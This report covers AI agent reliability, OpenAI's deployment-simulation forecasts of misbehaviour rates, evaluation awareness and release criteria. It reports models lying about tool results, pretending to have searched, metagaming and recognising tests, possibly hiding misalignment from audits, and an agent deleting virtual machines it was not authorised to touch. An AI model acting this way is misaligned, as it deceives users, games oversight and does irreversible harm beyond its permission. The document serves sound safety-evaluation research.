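Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, looked for the causes of inconsistent results using OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It solved about 42% of the tasks in some runs but not others.

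In a comparison with three runs per task, one agent succeeded in 57.6% of single runs and in all three runs on 45.4% of tasks. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all three runs on only 19% of them. If it always failed the same tasks and passed the rest, that figure would be 57.6%. The actual result is closer to the second case.

The most obvious possible cause of inconsistency is randomness in the choice of words. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it from three smaller models, with mixed results. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. None became fully reliable. Even harmless differences in what the agent sees can matter. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped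 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Vague instructions were a bigger cause. The researchers rewrote the tasks so that the criteria for success were explicit, and in another test let the agent try again up to five times. For the GPT-5 agent:

| Setting | One run | Three out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 57.6% | 45.4% |
| Clearer instructions | 68.1% | 57.6% |
| Retries without an explanation | 64.5% | 55.7% |
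| Retries with feedback on what went wrong | 73.0% | 63.2% |

So one attempt with clear instructions did slightly better than up to five blind retries. But Kimi 2.5 gained far more from blind retries (from 35.7% to 49.6% on three out of three) than from clearer instructions (to 38.2%).

A company would probably see smaller gains than these. The researchers took the clearer wording from the scripts that grade the tasks, and the feedback also drew on the grading, but a company has no such scripts for its customers' requests. The result also casts some doubt on the original scores. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that switches between them looks unreliable even though it may have acted reasonably each time.

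### Steady averages and unsteady tasks

Individual results can vary between runs even when the average is stable. In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) tested whether language models can write correct input for particle-physics software. They ran ten models on their own computer and repeated the 28 main tasks five times with the same prompts and settings. A fixed program graded the answers, so all the variation came from the models.

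The average score barely changed across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0126 for a typical model on a scale from 0 to 1. But 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task passed in some runs and failed in others. These changes have little effect on the average partly because the score gives partial credit, so one wrong beam energy can turn a pass into a fail while lowering the score by only a few points. Also, when a model fails a task it passed in an earlier run, it often passes another that it had failed, and no model's total number of passes varied by more than three.

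Singh and Vempati conclude that a lead of one or two passes doesn't show that one model is better than another. The result matters even more to a user who needs one particular task done, because the user can't tell from the benchmark average whether that task is among the 49. The study didn't repeat the test on models rented over the internet, such as the shop's, so their rate of flips could be higher or lower.

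### What the figures can do for a release decision

A high disagreement rate can be enough to stop a release. Suppose the manager would accept wrong answers to 1% of questions about refund eligibility. If the disagreement rate in a test with realistic wordings implies an error rate of at least 5%, the assistant has failed, and the team can conclude this without grading any answers. If the disagreement rate is low, the team still has to check a sample of the answers against the policy before release.

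Repeated runs also show what it would cost to work around the failures. Suppose the assistant fills in return labels, and a program can check each label against the order and discard bad ones before they do harm. An attempt costs 2 cents and a human agent costs $4 (both figures are invented). With the erratic agent from the earlier comparison, three attempts produce a good label 93.6% of the time, and the average cost is about 29 cents per label, including the human agents who handle the rest. With the agent that always fails the same 40%, retries don't help, and the average cost is about $1.64. Although both agents score 60%, the less consistent one is much cheaper to use here.

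If no program can check the result, the erratic agent's retries are useless, because nobody knows when to stop. Taking the majority answer of five runs would raise its accuracy on yes/no questions only from 60% to 68%. Withholding the answer unless the runs agree leaves many questions unanswered, as Pandey and colleagues found with Apple's model. And if an attempt pays out money, a retry can't undo the payment.

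In that situation the agent with fixed weaknesses is easier to manage, if the team knows what they are. If it always fails on warranties, the shop can send warranty questions to people. If the team can't name the weak spots, the agent's own confidence may not help. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Without known weak spots or a useful confidence signal, a person has to read every reply, and at $1 a reply the assistant may cost more than it saves.

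How much consistency an agent needs depends on whether someone checks its output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable when it works without review. They suggest that companies set minimum levels for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into production. These levels would presumably be higher for a bank than for a shop.

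Finally, repeated runs can show whether an update has broken something. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. The team runs every test request several times under the old configuration and the new one, and calls a request reliable if all its runs succeed. It then counts the requests that became reliable (b) and those that stopped being reliable (c), and calculates

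χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the update made no difference overall, a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Suppose the shop tries system prompt 15 on 300 requests, and 12 become reliable while 30 stop being reliable. The result is 7.7, so prompt 15 has very probably reduced reliability.

If 25 requests improve and 25 get worse, the net result is zero, but the 25 that got worse may include every question about recalled heaters. Someone should read those 25 before the release. Some will be false alarms, since 49 of Singh and Vempati's 280 results flipped without any update. The team can estimate how many flips to expect from chance by running the whole set under prompt 14 again and counting the requests whose results change.

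## Predicting behaviour in use by replaying real conversations

The shop can run prompts 14 and 15 on the same 300 requests to learn which handles those requests better, but this won't tell it how often either prompt will fail with next month's customers. OpenAI has published the most direct test so far of whether a developer can predict failure rates before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had new models answer messages from real ChatGPT conversations, counted the bad replies, and compared the counts with what the models did after release. They call the method deployment simulation.

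### The five steps

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave.

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and deletes the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in a set-up as close to the live product as the team can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
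4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grader prompt for each kind, and counts. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compares the rates.

Williams and colleagues write this set-up as 5.4 → 5.2, with the model that answers on the left and the source of the conversations on the right.

The fifth step lets OpenAI find out whether a forecast was wrong. A benchmark score usually isn't a prediction about use, so nothing that happens later can contradict it.

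The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show what would have happened next if GPT-5.4's answer had calmed an angry user or made one angrier. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

The study covers the reasoning ("Thinking") versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 700,000 come from GPT-5.4. The users had all let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information first. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through OpenAI's programming interface, so a product like the shop's assistant would not appear in the data.

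The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful responses to vulnerable users, such as hate speech or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the others are forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies.

The forecasts were compared with two alternatives. The first was a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI calls this set Challenging Prompts and reports it in its system cards, the documents it publishes with its models to describe tests, risks and safeguards. The set covers nine of the content categories. The second was the simplest possible forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one.

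The forecasts for GPT-5.4 deserve the most weight, because the researchers fixed them before they saw the outcomes. They registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The forecasts for the earlier models are retrospective. Here are some of the GPT-5.4 results, in flagged replies per 100,000:

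| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

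### Which way the rates would move

The best-known result is that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for Challenging Prompts. These were the cases, across three releases and the nine content categories that Challenging Prompts covers, in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The gap is smaller than it looks. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because no model had produced extremist content on those prompts and the test therefore predicted no change. In the ten cases where both methods gave a direction, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. (The simulation got all four right, and the prompts two.)

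The 13 cases were also selected because the real rate changed a lot, and a team preparing a release doesn't know which cases those will be. It only knows what its simulation predicts. In the published rates, there are 12 cases where the simulated rates for the old and new models differed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 10 of them, but the real rate changed by that much in only 7. Where the real rate barely changed, the simulation got the direction right in 8 of 14 cases and the prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

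A predicted jump in hate speech is therefore a good reason to look more closely before release, though the estimate of its size is less reliable.

### The previous model's rate as a rival forecast

Across 60 pairs of behaviour and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The rates run from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000, so any forecast that correctly treats fabricated facts as common and extremism as rare will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

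The registered test compared the forecasts more strictly. For a forecast p, and K flagged replies out of N, the score is

−(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) / N

A lower score means the outcome was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Large misses on common behaviours count most in this average, so a few categories determine the result. The simulation's score was much better on lying about tools but worse by about as much on fabricated facts, and its miss on calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining loss.

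The result also depends on which version of the analysis one reads:

| Version | Better than the previous model's rate | Better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone saw the outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with errors corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

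The only forecasts made before the release didn't clearly beat either rival. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected a mistake in the estimates from Challenging Prompts and changed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had miscopied as 74, to 267.7. They reported the corrections even though these made their own method look worse. But the final p-value of 0.047 doesn't count as confirmation, as they acknowledge.

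The previous model's rate is hard to beat as a forecast because most rates don't change much from one release to the next. The simulation came closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is partly unavoidable, since a forecast of no change will be nearly right when the rate barely changes. A team could reasonably start from the old rate and use the simulation to identify where that rate may no longer hold.

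### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people's conversations have changed. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by also running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations (5.4 → 5.4):

forecast / real rate = (rate in 5.4 → 5.4 / real rate) × (rate in 5.4 → 5.2 / rate in 5.4 → 5.4)

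In the first factor, the model and the traffic are the same, so any difference comes from the environment. In the second, only the conversations differ. The two effects can offset each other. If the environment halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by half, the forecast is 75% of the real rate, which makes the simulation look more accurate than it is.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and the live product's, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict what its customers will do. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are successive versions of the same product, so this was a mild test of how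 changes in traffic affect the forecasts.

Rates also vary from week to week while a single model is in use, partly because OpenAI adjusts its system prompts. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the difference between successive models. The researchers drew their conversations from long periods and now think more recent ones might have worked better. The shop would have the same problem if it used July's chats to predict how the assistant will handle returned Christmas presents.

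Before a release, a company can check its simulated environment by simulating the model it already has in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a check in which GPT-5.5 answered prefixes from its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. However, OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It plans to make it possible to check its forecasts for future models.

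### Finding misbehaviour that nobody had listed

Counting works only for behaviours on the list. OpenAI relies on the audit in the third step to find others. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated replies would have caught it before release. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT's traffic during the period.

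They had also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. To test this, they audited 700,000 real conversations after the release and found no such behaviour. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours, which brings the total risk of missing one to 5%.

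This argument assumes that the audit detects every new behaviour that appears at least ten times, and nobody has tested that assumption properly. The evidence for it comes from calculator hacking, which was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any of the models and so presumably one of the easiest to find.

### How often models recognise a test

Replayed conversations should also cause less evaluation awareness than ordinary tests, because the prompts come from real users. Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure this awareness in GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test. They had a monitor search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation. A second monitor looked for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade the model.

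| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the grader) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
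| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The copy usually recognised tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

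Replayed conversations thus resemble real ones on all three measures, but equal rates don't prove that a model can't tell them apart. Testing that would require showing the model one of each and asking which is real. The comparison also used GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model reads its predecessor's replies and might notice that it wouldn't have written them. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* says that the model doesn't realise it's in a test, but the data don't establish this.

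An average over all traffic can also obscure the cases that matter most. Few ordinary chats give a model the chance to disable its own monitoring. If a real user did give it that chance, the model might well suspect a test, even if it suspects one in only 5% of chats about recipes and homework.

### What recognition implies about behaviour

The mathematics results show that a model can recognise a test without thinking about it. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 99.93% of the AIME transcripts as tests, but it metagamed in only 1.46% of them. On a scheming test in which the model answers questions about scientific literature, it metagamed in none of 300 runs. Even a model that notices a test may solve the problem exactly as it would have otherwise. A detection rate near 100% therefore doesn't prove that the test result is wrong.

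Alignment tests provide better evidence of an effect. Monitors read the model's reasoning and actions and rated how much metagaming had influenced its decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 for the scheming tests and 72.7 for the reward-hacking tests, compared with less than 0.1 for real conversations. These scores are monitors' judgements, so to show that recognising a test caused a behaviour, researchers would have to add or remove the signs of a test and see whether the behaviour changes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models.

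Improvements in test results are hard to interpret if the model may be able to tell that it is being tested. OpenAI trained a version of its o3 model to reason about rules against scheming before it acts, and the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training may have worked, but the model may also have become better at spotting the tests, and OpenAI warns that this may have distorted the results.

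A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the lack of any mention doesn't prove the model was unaware either. Redwood Research argues that if models often notice audits and can hide their misalignment when they do, we shouldn't expect an assessment to detect it. It proposes measuring how well a model could evade detection and using that to decide how far to trust an assessment that finds no misalignment.

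Testers can also write more realistic tests. Igor Ivanov reports in a forum comment that he made his tests for scheming indistinguishable from production data. If he is right, such tests could cover dangerous situations that ordinary users rarely create. But this is a separate approach and doesn't check OpenAI's forecasts.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

An agent may call tools hundreds of times in a single task, and each result depends on the state of files, servers and networks at that moment. OpenAI can't restore all of that state. It also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because the test could cause the damage it is meant to predict. The shop has a smaller version of this problem, since the assistant mustn't pay out a refund again when the shop replays a refund conversation.

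Williams and colleagues had a second model invent the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and offered the simulator four kinds of help:

- the record of the original task, so that an identical command gets an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually run commands;
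- a database of past tool calls and their responses;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model the real and simulated versions of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulation had no help, the judge mistook it for the real version 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this environment, its rates of misaligned behaviour were roughly the same as in real use.

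A response can look realistic and still be wrong. If a real server would have refused a password and the simulated one accepts it, both versions may look equally plausible, but the agent goes on to do different things. The figure also isn't stable across models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, the simulated version passed for real only 42% of the time. (OpenAI has since simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra.)

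Some informal evidence supports the forecasts. In simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to. In one case from internal use, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others instead. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real internal use. But some of the prefixes came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol already in use inside the company, so the forecast was based partly on the traffic it was supposed to predict.

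The monitor that does the counting also has limits. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that the monitor gave the right severity in 97.6% of its readings of transcripts that people had labelled as serious (level 3 out of 4), but there were only 21 such transcripts. When the researchers removed a category from the monitor's instructions to imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, it rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious. It still gave 95% of them at least level 2, but OpenAI's staff mainly review levels 3 and 4.

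### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of about a million chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to publication in return for free access. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these chats. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

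In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models. Old conversations can reveal a new model's own faults. Replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 revealed its calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use, even though the original chats came from models that had never done it.

The method did much worse on six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly involve tools or longer tasks, with errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. The average error across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, was only a factor of 3.6, so a few extreme misses probably account for much of the 37-fold difference. The poor results are unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled chats contain at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

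Outside testers also can't see the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read to detect deception. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error on misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error on concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because the reasoning is often the only place where the uncertainty appears.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four laboratories on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. For the 11 models that also appear in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for alignment tests with artificial conversations, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because behaviour in everyday chats is informative about high-stakes behaviour or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may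 favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out such a bias, because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Rare harms, new uses and imperfect graders

OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the method's lower limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophe happens once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have a 90% chance of containing no example of it. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay more of the risky conversations and then correct for the imbalance, much as importance sampling does with replies. For now, OpenAI describes the simulation as a complement to adversarial testing.

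Correcting the sample wouldn't help with entirely new uses. If the shop raises its refund limit from $100 to $500, its archive contains no attempts to talk the assistant into a $500 refund. The release can also change the mix of conversations, because customers learn from using the assistant. For example, someone might discover that it gives in after the third complaint and post this online.

The check after release has a weakness too, because it uses the same graders as the forecast. If a grader catches only a fifth of real failures, and the true rate is 50 per 100,000 both before and after release, the forecast and the measured rate will both be 10 per 100,000, and the prediction will look perfect. False alarms can also hide errors by raising both rates equally. In five of the 20 categories, the graders flagged fewer than 10 per 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies, so one false alarm in 20,000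 replies would explain most of those flags. OpenAI reused graders that it had validated for earlier system cards.

The graders for deception also depend on models reasoning openly, which may become less reliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to infer Astra's behaviour from its reasoning.

OpenAI supplied the models, conversations, graders and judges of realism for this study of its own testing, and it has an interest in showing that the testing works. The registered forecasts and published corrections make the results more credible than those in an ordinary company report, but no independent group appears to have replicated them. An outsider can make a forecast with WildChat but can't check it without the developer's records. Other developers could repeat the whole study on their own traffic, and the shop could run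 a small version once its assistant has handled a few weeks of real conversations.

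## Turning measurements into release criteria

Suppose a simulation predicts that the shop's assistant will make 40 forbidden promises in every 100,000 conversations. To decide whether that is too many, the team needs a release criterion, a rule set before testing that specifies which results permit release. If the team waits until it has seen the results, it can always find a rule that the assistant meets.

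To write the rule, the team has to choose a tolerated level, such as a failure rate of 0.1%. It also has to decide whether the assistant passes when the best estimate is below 0.1%, or only when the upper confidence bound is. In a small test, a bad assistant can easily meet the first standard by luck. Finally, the team has to decide how much worse it is to release a bad assistant than to hold back a good one. With a fixed number of tests, a stricter limit makes it less likely that the team releases a bad assistant but more likely that it holds back a good one.

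### Allowing no failures in 3,000 tests

The claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean conversations to support. Suppose the manager settles for 0.1% and the team adopts the rule "release if 3,000 tests show no failure". An assistant with a true failure rate p passes with probability (1 − p)^3000:

| True failure rate | Chance that the assistant passes |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
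| 0.05% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 74% |

The rule protects the shop well against bad assistants, but it also blocks good ones. An assistant with half the tolerated failure rate passes less than a quarter of the time, and one with a tenth of the tolerated rate passes only about three times in four.

The team can reduce this risk by running more conversations and allowing a few failures. If it runs 6,300 and allows two failures, an assistant that fails in 0.1% of conversations passes only 5% of the time, but one that fails in 0.01% passes 97% of the time. At 2 cents per conversation, the larger test costs $126 instead of $60. A manager may still prefer the smaller test with no failures, because two recorded forbidden promises look worse than none, even though both results support the same upper bound on the failure rate.

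The release rule has to specify the number of tests. If it requires only that no failures occur, a team in a hurry can stop at 500 conversations, and an assistant that fails in 0.1% of conversations will pass 61% of the time.

### What a failure costs

Whether 0.1% is a sensible limit depends on what the assistant is worth and what each failure costs. Suppose the assistant saves the shop $120,000 a month compared with having human agents handle every conversation (another invented figure). At 2 million conversations a month, the shop would gain or lose:

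| True failure rate | $6 per failure | $60 per failure | $600 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +$118,800 | +$108,000 | $0 |
| 0.1% | +$108,000 | $0 | −$1,080,000 |
| 0.2% | +$96,000 | −$120,000 | −$2,280,000 |

At $60, the assistant breaks even at exactly 0.1%. At $6 the break-even rate is 1%, and at $600 it is 0.01%.

A different cost per failure can reverse the decision even when the test results stay the same. Suppose the team believes before testing that the failure rate is either 0.01% or 0.2%, with equal odds, and the test then finds one failure in 3,000. That result is 15 times as likely at the lower rate, so the probability that the rate is 0.01% is now 15 in 16. The rule forbids release, but at $60 per failure the shop would gain about $94,000 a month on average by releasing the assistant. At $600 per failure, it would lose about $143,000 a month on average. At that cost,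 it should expect a small loss even if the test finds no failures, because the assistant only breaks even at the lower rate and there is still a slight chance that the rate is 0.2%.

Testing the assistant cannot determine the cost per failure, which also depends on whose losses the manager counts. If the shop refuses to honour the promises, each one may cost it only $6 in staff time, while the customer loses a refund they were relying on.

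The College of Policing's *Validation and verification*, a guide for British police forces, advises weighing the consequences of missed cases and false alarms when testing a program. A force should have very little tolerance for missed cases that put someone at risk of death. It can accept more false alarms if each one only sends anti-burglary leaflets to an extra postcode. The guide also warns against using overall accuracy to judge predictions of rare events. If an event happens once in 1,000 cases, a program can be 99.9% accurate by never predicting it.

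### Comparing with the previous version

A team that can't agree on a tolerated level can instead require a new version to be no worse than the old one. Both versions get the same requests and the same grader, so some measurement errors cancel out. A new kind of tool has no old version, but the team can compare it with people. The College of Policing suggests giving the same interview transcript to the tool and to someone who routinely writes witness statements, then asking an expert which result is better.

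Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe such a comparison for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. An IT consulting firm uses their software to assess clients' systems. From the test results, the software calculates the probability that the new version is worse by more than a set margin:

ρ = P(new pass rate < old pass rate − δ)

The margin δ is 3 percentage points by default. If ρ is at least 80%, the software blocks the new version. If ρ is between 50% and 80%, a person reviews the case. If ρ is below 50%, the new version passes this part of the gate.

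Unlike the 3,000-test rule, which requires the team to show that the assistant is good, this rule passes a new version unless the data suggest that it is worse. With the default settings and no data, ρ is 47%, so the formula alone would let the new version through. The software therefore needs its separate rule for missing evidence, under which missing results can lead to "not evaluable" or a manual review, but never to a pass.

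Zeloni and colleagues treat the two test runs as independent even when they share the same questions. They consider this cautious because it overstates the uncertainty of the difference between the runs. But with a cut-off of 50%, the extra uncertainty hardly changes which versions pass. It mainly sends versions to manual review that would otherwise be blocked. In simulations where the new version was worse, the settings meant for real decisions still promoted it 22% to 35% of the time, compared with 29% to 42% for a naive gate.

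Even a perfect comparison with the previous version would allow slow decline. If each version's pass rate is 2 points lower than the last, every version is within the margin, but the pass rate falls by 20 points over ten releases. The team can prevent this by also comparing each version with a fixed older one, or by setting an absolute minimum pass rate. The minimum is also necessary if the old version was never good enough.

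### Separate minimum levels or one weighted score

Most products have to meet several requirements. A team can set a minimum level for each or combine them into a single score.

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, set five minimum levels for a marketing assistant still in development. At least 80% of tasks had to succeed, 90% of multi-step research tasks had to keep their context, 95% of safety tests had to pass, 80% of answers that needed sources had to cite them, and 95% of replies had to arrive within 15 seconds. The gate promoted a build that met all five levels, rejected one if any result fell below 70% of its required level, and sent the rest to the engineers. In 38 test runs, it rejected two builds, both of which it would have promoted without the citation requirement.

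Maiorano set several of the levels a little below what earlier builds had achieved. For example, the level for task success was 80% because earlier builds had managed 92% to 95%. Such levels are good for catching a sudden breakdown, but they don't show what users can tolerate. Maiorano calls the safety level near-zero tolerance, yet a build can fail one safety test in 20 and still meet that level. A build that fails 30% of the safety tests goes to the engineers and isn't automatically rejected. The set of test questions also grew from 59 to 133 during the study, so 80% didn't mean the same thing throughout.

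Adding requirements makes it more likely that a good system will be held back by mistake. If a good system has a 10% chance of missing each of five requirements by bad luck, and these chances are independent, it will miss at least one of them 41% of the time.

A minimum level also covers only what it measures. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) studies agents that write small programs while they work and save them for later tasks. The benchmark's main score counts completed tasks. When the researchers tested 222 of the saved programs on new inputs, 215 ran without errors but got every answer wrong. Programs written by people passed all the same tests, so the tests weren't impossible. The agents, all built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, had completed only about a third of their tasks, so a strict pass-rate rule would have blocked their release anyway. But a rule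 based only on completed tasks doesn't check whether the programs an agent saves will work on new inputs.

With a weighted score, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. This avoids the pile-up of false holds, but it can also hide a serious fault. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, describe a dashboard at the bank BNP Paribas that lets people without programming skills review test results. Its Trust Factor, on a scale from 0 to 100, combines resistance to cyberattacks (35%), toxicity (25%), privacy (20%) and robustness (20%). The researchers tested four open-weight models:

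| Model | Cyber resistance | Toxicity | Trust Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.375 | 0.750 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.250 | 0.625 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.375 | 0.750 | 66.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.500 | 0.596 | 67.0 |

Higher scores are better in every column. Every model scored 1.000 for robustness, on a simplified substitute test, and 0.728 for privacy, on a check of synthetic documents that didn't involve the model. Together, these two scores add 34.6 points to every total, more than half of it. The dashboard marks the robustness test as a substitute, but the total doesn't show this.

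All four models' totals fall in the middle band, between 40 and 70 points. If Llama's toxicity score rose to 0.90, its total would be 70.2 and it would enter the top band, even though its resistance to cyberattacks would remain in the lowest. A supplier that knew the weights could work on whichever score was easiest to raise. Quériaux and colleagues call the total a navigational summary rather than a verdict, and they describe the boundaries between the bands as policy choices. The bank has deployed the dashboard, but none of the four runs was used in a release decision.

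They also tested whether the dashboard helps people read results. Ten participants answered 42 of 60 questions correctly with it, compared with 27 of 60 from the raw files. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Nine of the ten were AI researchers rather than the compliance staff the tool is for. Participants did worse with the dashboard on one task, counting the benchmarks behind the results (3 of 10 correct, down from 7). This is worrying because someone who approves a release needs to know how much testing the scores are based on.

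### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Frontier laboratories set capability thresholds to limit the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. If a model shows a specified level of dangerous ability, the laboratory's policy requires stronger safeguards. This lets the laboratory release a capable model with extra protection and put the most effort into the models that need it.

This criterion gives a developer an incentive not to look too hard for the ability, because crossing the threshold brings extra work and delay. The developer also needs a criterion for whether the safeguards are strong enough, which may require a failure rate.

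A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it can combine several kinds of evidence. The argument is often a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the supporting claims and evidence below. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases were first introduced formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and are now also used in the car industry, healthcare and other fields.

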